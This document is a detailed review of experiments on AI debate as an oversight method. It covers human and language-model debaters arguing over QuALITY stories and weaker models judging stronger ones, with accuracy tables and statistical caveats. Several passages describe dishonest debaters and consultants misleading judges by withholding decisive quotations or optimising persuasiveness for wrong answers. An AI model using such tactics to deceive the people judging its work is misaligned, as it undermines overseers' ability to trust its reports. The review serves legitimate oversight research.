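The dishonest debaters were mostly colleagues and contractors, who may have missed strategies that a more determined opponent would find. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to try to defeat the debate rules and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. Barnes planned to run a small pilot, then add participants or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The December 2020 update described the obfuscated arguments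 but did not report how often dishonest debaters had won.

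## Human debaters arguing over a story the judge has not read

In three experiments published in 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University reported accuracy rates and used control groups, both of which the OpenAI debates lacked. They used the QuALITY stories instead of physics problems. In the first two experiments, arguments for both answers did not help judges. In the third, judges did better after a debate than after questioning a single consultant.

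### Quotations helped, arguments did not

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested debates with one argument for each answer and no replies. Fourteen experienced freelance writers read the stories in full. For each question, a writer defended an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each from the story. Nobody told the writers which answer was correct, but they could use the story to try to work it out. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

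The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds to view the full story, far too little time to read it, and then 30 seconds to choose between two answers. They received 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents if they were right. In the first version, they saw only the story. In the second, they also saw the snippets for both answers and could click on one to jump to that place in the story. The third version added the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each version, and no worker saw the same question twice.

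Some of the wrong answers had tempted earlier readers who skimmed the story, some had tempted those who read all of it, and about half had tempted both groups. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| What the judge saw | Wrong answer tempted both groups | Tempted skimmers only | Tempted full readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0 | 70.2 | 62.5 |
| Story and snippets | 73.3 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
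| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7 | 71.2 | 67.7 |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, even though writers defending wrong answers had chosen half of them. When judges also saw the arguments, accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower than with snippets alone, a difference Parrish and colleagues treat as no clear effect. The published data cover 1,472 questions, or roughly 4,400 verdicts in each version, so a large benefit from the arguments would very likely have shown up.

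The judges may not have paid the arguments much attention. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets alone and 57 seconds with up to 1,000 characters of argument added, and three seconds is too short to read that much text. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after being misled. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to judges' accuracy, but those who read the snippets did significantly better than those who didn't. Judges were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, even though the arguments for wrong answers were as long as those for correct ones.

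In the pilot, time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy, so the time limit was probably not why the arguments failed. Parrish and colleagues suspected they failed because the writers worked independently, which meant that neither argument pointed out what was wrong with the other.

### Adding a round of rebuttals

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They paid new freelancers (reported as ten in one place and twelve in another) to attack the existing arguments, with the option of adding new snippets. One question was about an alien ship's main concern, and the wrong answer was that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

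The researchers also chose their judges more carefully. They hired 32 people from 144 applicants, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes for each verdict and could still consult the story. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals, and could abstain from either. At first, the payments made answering worthwhile only if a judge was at least 60% sure. The judges were overconfident, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75%.

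These are the final verdicts, in per cent. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the abstentions.

| Threshold and material | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, snippets only | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
| 60%, snippets, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
| 75%, snippets only | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| 75%, snippets, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

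The arguments and rebuttals made no significant difference. Under the lower threshold, judges who read them were wrong slightly more often, and under the higher threshold, the answers they gave were as accurate as the other judges'. The degrees of freedom that Parrish and colleagues report suggest that their test covered only 13 judges, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the figures show no sign of a benefit.

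Bad writing doesn't seem to be the reason. Members of the team read four of the stories and rated the arguments from 1 to 10, based on whether they could think of a more convincing one. Arguments for correct and wrong answers averaged 7.5 and 7.2 respectively, and rebuttals averaged 7.9 and 7.1. Between 85% and 90% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the opposing argument.

The questions may have been part of the problem. Some had one true and one false answer, so the writers defending the true one could point to the facts. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers were defensible up to a point. Parrish and colleagues suspect that these interpretive questions make reading comprehension an especially hard subject for debate.

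In both experiments, the judge could search the story. This made the comparison demanding, because the arguments had to improve on what a person could learn from a quick search guided by well-chosen quotations.

### Debaters who can quote a story the judge cannot see

Michael and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the experiment with rebuttals, did not give the judge access to the story. They recruited 19 people: twelve undergraduates from the university's debating team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Participants served as both debaters and judges, but each could judge only one question per story. They earned an hourly wage and competed for places on leaderboards.

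Each debate began with the judge stating a probability for each answer, almost always close to 50%. The two debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, then took turns. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions, demand evidence and give new probabilities, which both debaters saw. The judge decided when to stop. The software held back the speeches in each round until both were ready, because liars tended to take longer and the delay would have revealed who was lying.

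The judge's only direct evidence about the story came through a quotation tool. When a debater selected a passage, the tool copied it word for word into the speech and highlighted it in yellow. A side panel showed all the quotations so far in story order, which helped the judge work out the sequence of events. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including at most 250 of quotation, so one round could reveal no more than 1.8% of an average story. The consultant's character limits were twice as high.

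Judges often asked for the sentences before and after a quotation, because a genuine passage may not mean what the debater claims. When Khan and colleagues later adapted the tool for language models, they told judges to trust only quotations that the tool had verified.

Each extra round reduced the judge's score by a penalty small enough that a judge who was 90% sure would still gain from another round if it could justify 92%. The researchers scored each debater by the same logarithmic rule, using the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. They left out the penalty because it would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

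Several of these rules came out of pilots. Michael and colleagues first tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Judges stayed confused about basic things that nobody addressed, and debaters kept returning to the same points because they couldn't tell whether they had answered them. Honest debaters also tended to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who hadn't read the story.

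### The spy, the Cubans and the invoice

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of one question under all four of their conditions: human debate, AI debate, human consultancy and AI consultancy. They picked the question as an illustration, so it isn't typical, but it shows how much the outcome depends on which quotations the judge sees. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

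In the human debate, the debater for the wrong answer had an excellent quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later passage in which the police have arrested the Cubans, who claim that a fat little Russian framed them. After the first round, the judge was 70% sure of the wrong answer. The honest debater then showed that Pashkov had taken an invoice for ammunition from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car for the police to find. After the third round, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer.

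The human consultant defended the wrong answer and relied on the same line about a disturbance. This judge was suspicious and asked what a debater on the other side would quote. The consultant mentioned the arrest but left out the invoice in the car and the Cubans' claim that someone had framed them. The judge also asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. After eleven speeches by the consultant, the judge gave up and assigned a 60% probability to the wrong answer.

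The AI debaters found the relevant passages but repeated the same two or three quotations for several rounds. The judge ended the debate because it had become circular, assigning a 65% probability to the correct answer. The AI consultant happened to defend the correct answer and convinced the judge, so its success can't be compared directly with the human consultant's failure.

### An advantage of ten points

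Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. The quotation figures count only new material, out of a possible 500 characters per round.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | Characters quoted per round | Bits gained per round | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.09 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
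| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.01 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.01 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). The estimated ceiling on accuracy was 92.5%, but the real one may be higher because participants could sometimes guess what the question writer had in mind. In one debate, a debater pointed out that the story contradicted both answers, and the judge still chose the one marked correct.

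Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies and revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%, so debate's advantage didn't come from showing the judge more of the text. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with evidence. Dishonest human consultants misled the judge in 40% of their sessions.

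Information gained is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the judge's final to initial probability on the correct answer. A judge who goes from 50% to certainty in the correct answer gains one bit. Judges were right 84% of the time but gained only 0.09 bits per round, because this measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who goes from 50% to 99% on the wrong answer loses 5.6 bits, which is more than the total gain from five correct verdicts given with certainty.

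The average scores also show that judges, though usually right, were too confident when they were wrong. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% confidence would average −0.63 before the penalty for extra rounds. The actual average after human debates was −0.89. In the other three conditions, judges averaged below −1, so they would have done better to declare 50% at the start and stop.

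Judges were best calibrated in human debates, but even there they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. At lower confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. If developers used such verdicts as training rewards, the confident mistakes would matter most, because nobody would think to check them.

### How much weight the result can bear

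The reported percentages correspond to 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. If judges had gotten one more debate wrong, the p-value would have been about 0.06. A 95% interval for debate's advantage runs from roughly zero to 21 percentage points, so the data are consistent with debate being very useful or barely better than consultancy.

That calculation treats the sessions as independent, but they weren't, because the same few people judged many of them and some questions came up more than once. Michael and colleagues therefore fitted a model that allows judges to differ in skill, both overall and in each condition. In this model, an average judge is right about 86% of the time after human debates and 75% after human consultancies. The difference remains significant, but barely (p = 0.0487).

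The study had only 19 judges, so each one could affect the results a lot. The two best judges, who both co-wrote the study, were right in all 36 human debates they judged. Accuracy in the remaining debates was about 80%. That figure can't be fairly compared with the 74% for consultancy, which still includes the consultancies these two judged, but it gives an idea of how different the result might have been with 19 other judges.

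The order of data collection also complicates the comparison. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 and developed the consultancy condition only in June. When regular feedback sessions started, the participants were experienced at judging human debates but still learning how to question a consultant, which may have made consultancy look worse than it would with equally practised judges. General practice at reading evidence could instead have made consultancy look better, since the consultancies came later. The statistical model adjusts for who the judge was, but not for their practice with each format.

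The study also covers only one type of task. Michael repeated this caveat in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, but maintained that the result is a reason to use debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough.

### What the AI debaters of 2023 showed

The AI debater and consultant were both a version of GPT-4 that could read the whole story. The researchers gave it the rules and two sample transcripts but did not train it to debate. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies, and neither figure differed significantly from judges' accuracy in either human condition.

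The model argued poorly. It used about a quarter of its quotation allowance in debates, and 35% of what it quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated its engagement with the opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, against 2.5 for people. It also lied badly, often giving itself away when it defended a wrong answer as a consultant. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that its training to be helpful and honest may partly explain this, and that better prompts might have improved its performance.

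They read the two sets of results together as a trend, though the samples are too small to establish one. Going from weak AI debaters to skilled human ones, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If the trend is real, debate should become more valuable as AI systems become more persuasive. But the margin of error in the AI sessions alone includes a ten-point advantage for debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was about 12 points larger in the human sessions than in the AI ones, with a margin of error of about 16 points. The human debaters and GPT-4 also differed in much more than skill.

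The AI result is best treated as a finding about one lightly prompted model in 2023. Khan and colleagues used better-optimised models a year later, and their human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. Researchers are still running such experiments with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used model debaters and three fixed rounds.

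### Why the experiments disagree

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues didn't: their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't look at the story. The experiments also differed in the debaters, the judges' training and the baseline. No single experiment varied all of these one at a time, but some explanations fit the data better than others.

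Adding rounds is probably not enough by itself to make judges more accurate. Parrish and colleagues' judges did no better when they saw rebuttals as well as opening arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used trained models as debaters, likewise reports that judges were as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn ones. Michael and colleagues argue that if the judge can always ask for another round, a debater has to expect that any lie will be attacked. The writers in Parrish and colleagues' experiments faced no such pressure. In the second experiment, different people wrote the rebuttals after the original writers had finished, so nobody had to defend a claim. None of the studies tested this explanation by comparing debates with a known last round to debates without one.

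Questions from the judge probably helped, judging by the pilots, but the researchers reported no accuracy figures for the pilots. Judges could question consultants too, so interaction alone can't explain the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy. Interaction also isn't essential for high accuracy, since judges in Khan and colleagues' basic form of debate only read a finished transcript and were still far more accurate than judges with no debate.

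The debaters' motivation is a less convincing explanation. Parrish and colleagues paid their writers a bonus for each judge they persuaded, and a larger one if they were defending a wrong answer. The resulting arguments were reasonably good. The students had no such bonuses. They had training in answering an opponent, which freelance writers may lack, but no experiment gave both groups the same task.

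Using more careful judges doesn't seem to be enough either. Parrish and colleagues moved from 194 hurried crowd workers to 16 selected judges with five minutes per verdict, and the arguments still didn't help. Judges in the first experiment improved by about four points with practice, but equally in all three versions. Michael and colleagues' judges had months of practice, also worked as debaters, and met to discuss what had gone wrong. This may have taught them to use arguments in a way the other judges never learned. But they all judged under the new rules, so the effect of their experience can't be separated from the effect of the rules.

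Hiding the story is a more plausible explanation. Judges who see only quotations have to rely on the debaters, while those who can search the text need the arguments less, and many of the crowd workers seem to have ignored them. But when the story was hidden, judges were also allowed to ask questions and debaters could respond to each other.

The difference in baselines may matter most, because it means the results don't contradict each other. Parrish and colleagues gave both groups of judges the same quotations from both sides and asked whether arguments added anything. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts were better than one. A dishonest consultant can withhold the passage that would settle the question, as happened with the invoice in "The Cool War", but an opponent will produce it. That would be enough to make debate better than consultancy even if the arguments were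 worthless. To test whether the arguments help, an experiment would have to show judges the quotations that both debaters chose, without the arguments or the story. None of the three experiments included that condition.

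## Language model debaters arguing over a hidden story

Khan and colleagues made the missing comparison in a study that used language models as the debaters. Using models also let them make the debaters gradually more persuasive, which nobody can do with students, and see whether judges became more or less accurate. They ran the experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, mostly with GPT-4-Turbo.

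### How the debates and consultancies ran

The questions came from the strictest part of QuALITY. Every reader with unlimited time had answered them correctly, but fewer than half of the readers who only skimmed the story had done so. In many of the experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, so the judge's only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the story.

In each of three rounds, both debaters write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. Each first writes private notes. The prompt instructs debaters to plan a case and pick quotes in the first round, look for flaws in the opponent's argument in the second, and answer the opponent's criticism in the third. The two debaters' prompts differ only in the assigned answer, and nobody tells them which answer is correct.

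Khan and colleagues also tried giving advice on deception to the debater assigned the wrong answer. Judges became more accurate, but usually because that debater admitted its answer was wrong. Training with human feedback had made the models reluctant to defend falsehoods, and they often conceded even when told not to. Accuracy gained from these concessions would disappear if the debater kept lying. The researchers therefore chose prompts by how often debaters won, since a debater that concedes loses.

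Debaters aimed for 100 words and consultants for 200, and the software rejected drafts that were much shorter or longer. Model judges tend to prefer longer arguments, so without these limits the researchers couldn't tell whether a new method produced better arguments or only longer ones.

Human judges took part in a static and an interactive version of each protocol. In the static version, they read a finished transcript and gave a verdict. Consultancy requires a questioner, so GPT-4-Turbo filled that role in static consultancies. In the interactive version, the human judge could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds.

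Khan and colleagues hired 30 judges at $35 an hour and trained them on easier questions about magazine articles, showing them the correct answers afterwards. They chose 21 for the experiments based on how often each agreed with the others and how well each explained a verdict. They ignored accuracy because a developer who doesn't know the answers couldn't use it to select judges.

### Making a debater more persuasive without training it

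The main method was best-of-N, which changes the arguments a model submits but not the model itself. It works like this:

1. The debater writes N drafts of its next argument, often 16.
2. Software marks each quotation as verified or unverified.
3. A scoring model, which can't see the story, reads each draft and estimates how likely the debater's answer is to be correct. The opponent's real argument doesn't exist yet, so a stock sentence takes its place, claiming that the opponent's own answer is the best choice.
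4. The draft with the highest estimate goes into the debate.

The scoring model was GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions much like the judge's, so the debater in effect tested each argument on a copy of the judge. The procedure doesn't require an answer key and works the same way for both sides.

The other method was critique followed by revision. A critic that can read the story writes several criticisms of the debater's draft. It might suggest a better quote or warn that a quote helps the other side. A scoring model picks the most useful criticism, and the debater uses it to rewrite the argument. The critic always tries to strengthen the argument for the assigned answer, even if that answer is wrong.

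Best-of-N worked better. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts won 77% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo writing a single draft. The gains shrank quickly for stronger models. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts won only 53% of the time against GPT-4-Turbo with four, and 32 drafts were no better than 16. When GPT-4-Turbo revised each argument once, using the best of 16 criticisms, its win rate against its unrevised arguments was just 50.4%.

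### Accuracy with human and model judges

These are the judges' accuracy rates when GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 16 drafts, was the debater or consultant:

| Judge | Unaided | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debate's advantage was clear in the static version (p = 0.001) and borderline in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Unaided people answered a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain over no help is approximate.

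The human result is better supported than the one Michael and colleagues obtained with student debaters. Khan and colleagues first ran seven smaller trials with different prompts, models and argument lengths. Across all the trials, judges were right in 86% to 92% of static debates, and debate did better than consultancy in every trial that included both. But the same 21 people did all the judging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also limits the finding to consultants who defend the wrong answer half the time.

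Model judges with access to the story scored 92.5%. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60% of the gap in scores between unaided judges and judges with the story.

Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran the published code for about $60, using GPT-4-Turbo in every role, 40 questions and no best-of-N. The judge was right 40% of the time unaided and 82.5% after a debate. With a consultant, it was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer and 32.5% when it defended the wrong one. Those two figures average 65%. Fleming gives 57.5%, which doesn't match the counts in the same table. The rerun supports the main comparison, with a margin of error of about 12 points on the debate figure. It didn't vary persuasiveness, so it provides no evidence about its effect.

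Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the decisive evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer picked poor quotes.

One of those debates was about two visitors from other planets who meet in Tangier. One is researching human flesh as a source of protein, and the other is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The question is what Paul, one of the two, is doing there. Each debater quoted one visitor's description of his job and claimed that Paul was speaking. Both quotes were genuine, but neither named the speaker. In the next line of the story, Paul frowns and complains that such tourism could spoil a lot of good meat. The debater with the correct answer never quoted that line and instead repeated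 the same passage for three rounds. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

Judges' confidence was more trustworthy here than in Michael and colleagues' study. In static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. If anything, judges were underconfident after debates. They had practised giving calibrated probabilities beforehand and could not report more than 95% confidence, which may have prevented some of the extreme confidence that hurt the earlier judges' scores.

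Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy as judges. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

### Rating the debaters against one another

To compare persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament. Each was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 or Claude 1.3 with a set number of drafts or criticisms. The tournament used the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar records, and took 40 matches instead of the 190 needed for every debater to play every other.

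Each match covered 291 questions, and the two debaters argued each question twice, swapping answers the second time. A program then found the Elo ratings that best predicted the win rates. With plain Claude 2.1 set at zero, GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts rated 141 across three model judges, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts rated −60.

The researchers then used the answer key to give each debater two further ratings, one for defending correct answers (E_C) and one for defending wrong ones (E_I). Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

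Finally, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Khan and colleagues call the correlation strong and show it as a plot, without stating a slope in the text. The trend also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo did the judging. The Elo formula gives a sense of scale:

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_I − E_C)/400))

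If the correct side already has an advantage of 200 points, another 10 points adds about one percentage point to accuracy.

### Why persuasiveness and accuracy can come apart

The formula contains only the difference between the two ratings. Raising both by the same amount makes a debater more persuasive but leaves the judge exactly as accurate as before. In this invented example, a developer improves a debater in three alternative ways, each of which raises its average rating by 100 points:

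| Debater | Rating when correct | Rating when wrong | Win rate against the original | Judge accuracy against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | −50 | 50% | 64% |
| Improves mostly when correct | 200 | 0 | 62% | 76% |
| Improves equally | 150 | 50 | 63% | 64% |
| Improves mostly when wrong | 100 | 100 | 64% | 50% |

A debater's win rate is the average of its win rates when arguing for the correct answer and for the wrong one. For example, the debater that improves mostly when correct wins 81% of debates when arguing for the correct answer (200 against −50) and 43% when arguing for the wrong one (0 against 50), an average of 62%.

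A developer who doesn't have the correct answers sees only the win rates. They are nearly identical, and the debater with the highest one is the debater that reduces the judge to guessing. Training for persuasiveness is therefore safe only if it helps the correct side more than the incorrect side, and the developer can't tell from win rates whether it does.

On the QuALITY stories, it did help the correct side more. This may be partly because an invented story usually contains more passages that support the correct answer, so a more thorough search benefits that side. The more persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotes, and fewer fabricated ones. As the rounds went on, the scoring model rated the correct side's drafts as more convincing and the wrong side's as less convincing.

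In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped them mainly when they argued for wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the same result as judges agreeing more often with stronger consultants. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so optimisation has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

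Some of this decline is simple arithmetic. If a consultant convinces the judge in a share w_C of cases when it is right and w_I when it is wrong, then

average win rate = ½ (w_C + w_I)

judge accuracy = ½ (w_C + 1 − w_I)

The plain GPT-4-Turbo consultant in Fleming's rerun won 97.5% of the time when it was right and 67.5% when it was wrong. Almost any further gain in its win rate must come from winning more often when it is wrong, so each extra point of average win rate lowers the judge's accuracy by about a point. If a consultant always won, the judge's accuracy would be 50%. Khan and colleagues added that point to their data before fitting the line, which is logically sound but makes the downward trend look better supported than it would from the observations alone.

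Debate has no such built-in decline, because one debater always wins when it faces a copy of itself, and the judge could in principle choose the correct one every time. The rise in accuracy under debate is therefore more informative than the fall under consultancy.

The cause of the rise is less clear. The underlying model affected persuasiveness more than the number of drafts did, so the trend across all 20 debaters partly reflects differences between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models, which may also be worse at finding evidence. When the model stayed the same, accuracy still rose with the number of drafts, though over a narrower range, which supports the claim about optimisation.

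The evidence for a trend is even weaker with human judges. When people judged debates by two lower-rated models, Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16, they were less accurate than in any of the GPT-4 trials. The two models gave very similar results, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart. People and models apparently find different things persuasive, so a rating from model judges may not predict how a debater will affect people.

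### Evidence or argument

The judges could not read the story, and debate may have helped them mainly by finding the relevant passages. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and had the debaters only argue, only quote the story, or do both. The judge did worst with arguments alone. It did much better with quotes alone than with both, so adding arguments on balance helped the side with the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiments because people find debates with arguments more natural to read.

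This fits the results of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges benefited from snippets but not from arguments. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. But no human judge in that study saw the quotes alone, and people may get more from the arguments than GPT-4-Turbo did. Longer debates didn't help the model judges either, which were most accurate after one or two rounds. The researchers used three rounds so that each debater could criticise and then reply.

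Elasky and colleagues also attribute debate's success on hidden stories to the evidence it brings out, and note smaller gains elsewhere. Khan and colleagues tried tasks without hidden text before they settled on QuALITY. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, and on nine of them it did worse than a single model answering directly. Claude 2 gained nothing from judging debates between copies of GPT-4. The researchers suspected that the weaker judge couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. Other teams have since used stronger models to retest the persuasiveness trend without hidden text.

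The optimisation was also mild. Choosing the best of 16 drafts can only select text the model was already fairly likely to write, whereas training could teach it tactics it would almost never have tried. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes parallel work on hidden QuALITY stories and a plan to move on to reinforcement learning once debate had worked without it. Later teams have trained debaters with reinforcement learning.

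The benefit depended partly on how well the scoring model matched the judge. When Khan and colleagues replaced the scoring model with GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, judges were less accurate and their accuracy was less closely linked to the debaters' skill.

All the debaters had been trained to be helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Fleming had hoped to test a model without that training but couldn't get the modified code to work.

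The models are now several generations old, and the trend covers only the range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo. The data don't rule out that, beyond some level of skill, further improvement could help debaters more when they defend wrong answers than when they defend right ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that wrong positions seemed at least as persuasive as correct ones in a different setting, with panels of identical model judges.

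## Weaker models judging stronger ones when nothing is hidden

Debates about a story the judge can't read mainly test whether debate can supply facts that the judge lacks. Several teams have tested whether debate also helps with difficult reasoning by showing the debaters and a weaker judge model the same problem. The results from 2024 were mostly disappointing. Newer models have done better on some tasks, though in a format that differs from the one Irving and colleagues proposed.

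### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues turned nine existing sets of questions into choices between a correct and a wrong answer and used 128 questions from each. On three tasks, only the debaters could read a text that helped with the question:

- QuALITY, the long stories from earlier studies
- BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles
- GPQA, very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation of the answer

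On the other six, everyone saw the same material:

- GPQA again, without the explanation
- MMLU, exam questions in many school and college subjects
- TruthfulQA, questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems, with short computer programs as the two answers
- PrOntoQA, artificial logic problems
- MMMU, college-level questions that include images

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the debater and the consultant. In debates, it wrote four drafts of each argument and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. The weakest judge was Gemma 7B, followed by GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were about equally strong. The strongest was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could process images.

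Debate beat assigned consultancy across the tasks, a result that earlier work had shown only for QuALITY. (The study contradicts itself on whether the difference was statistically significant for the image questions.) The comparison with an unaided judge was less favourable:

| Judge | Three tasks with a hidden text | Five text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
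| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the image questions, debate made no significant difference either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues argue that GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro provide the fairest test of debate when nothing is hidden. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. This is reasonable, but it leaves only one small gain and one inconclusive result. The gain also comes from one of four comparisons, and its p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

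Even on the tasks with a hidden text, debate came second. Every judge was most accurate when it simply read the text itself.

The judges' training may have held them back. Developers mostly tune models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges on debates but didn't try it.

### Judges that missed a correct rebuttal

The logic problems should suit debate very well. Each one gives facts, such as that Fae is a cat, and rules, and asks whether a conclusion follows. The correct answer comes with a chain of valid steps. The experimenters made the wrong answer by reversing statements in that chain, so that "is" became "is not". A debater only has to point to a bad step, and the judge can check it against the rules.

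Kenton and colleagues read 12 of these debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information.

In Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, most failures happened because the debater with the correct answer picked poor quotes. When the difficulty lies in the reasoning, it is apparently not enough for a debater to find the flaw, because the judge also has to recognise it as a flaw. This is a problem for the basic idea of debate, which assumes that a judge who can't find an error can still see it once someone points it out. But the judge here was as capable as the debaters, and 12 failures can show how debates go wrong but not how often they do.

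The researchers also read 12 failed debates from TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the interpretation that suited its answer. Two failed because the honest debater argued badly, and two because an inattentive judge let the dishonest debater direct it to only part of the question. Of the remaining two, one failed because the judge made a logical error and the other because it depended on a fact the judge could not look up.

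Changing the format had little effect on judges' accuracy. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and about as accurate when debaters wrote a single draft as when they chose from four. Showing the judge six worked examples didn't help, and neither did letting one debater speak after the other. Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning in the transcript.

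### More persuasive debaters, but not more accurate judges

Kenton and colleagues also repeated Khan and colleagues' test of whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. They rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one writing a single draft and the other writing four. Each debate had only opening arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the main judge.

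All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. On the tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and the advantage of defending the correct answer seemed to grow slightly with a debater's rating. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together, judges' accuracy varied less, and the advantage showed no clear trend with rating. This may be because a judge that can see the whole problem depends less on the debaters.

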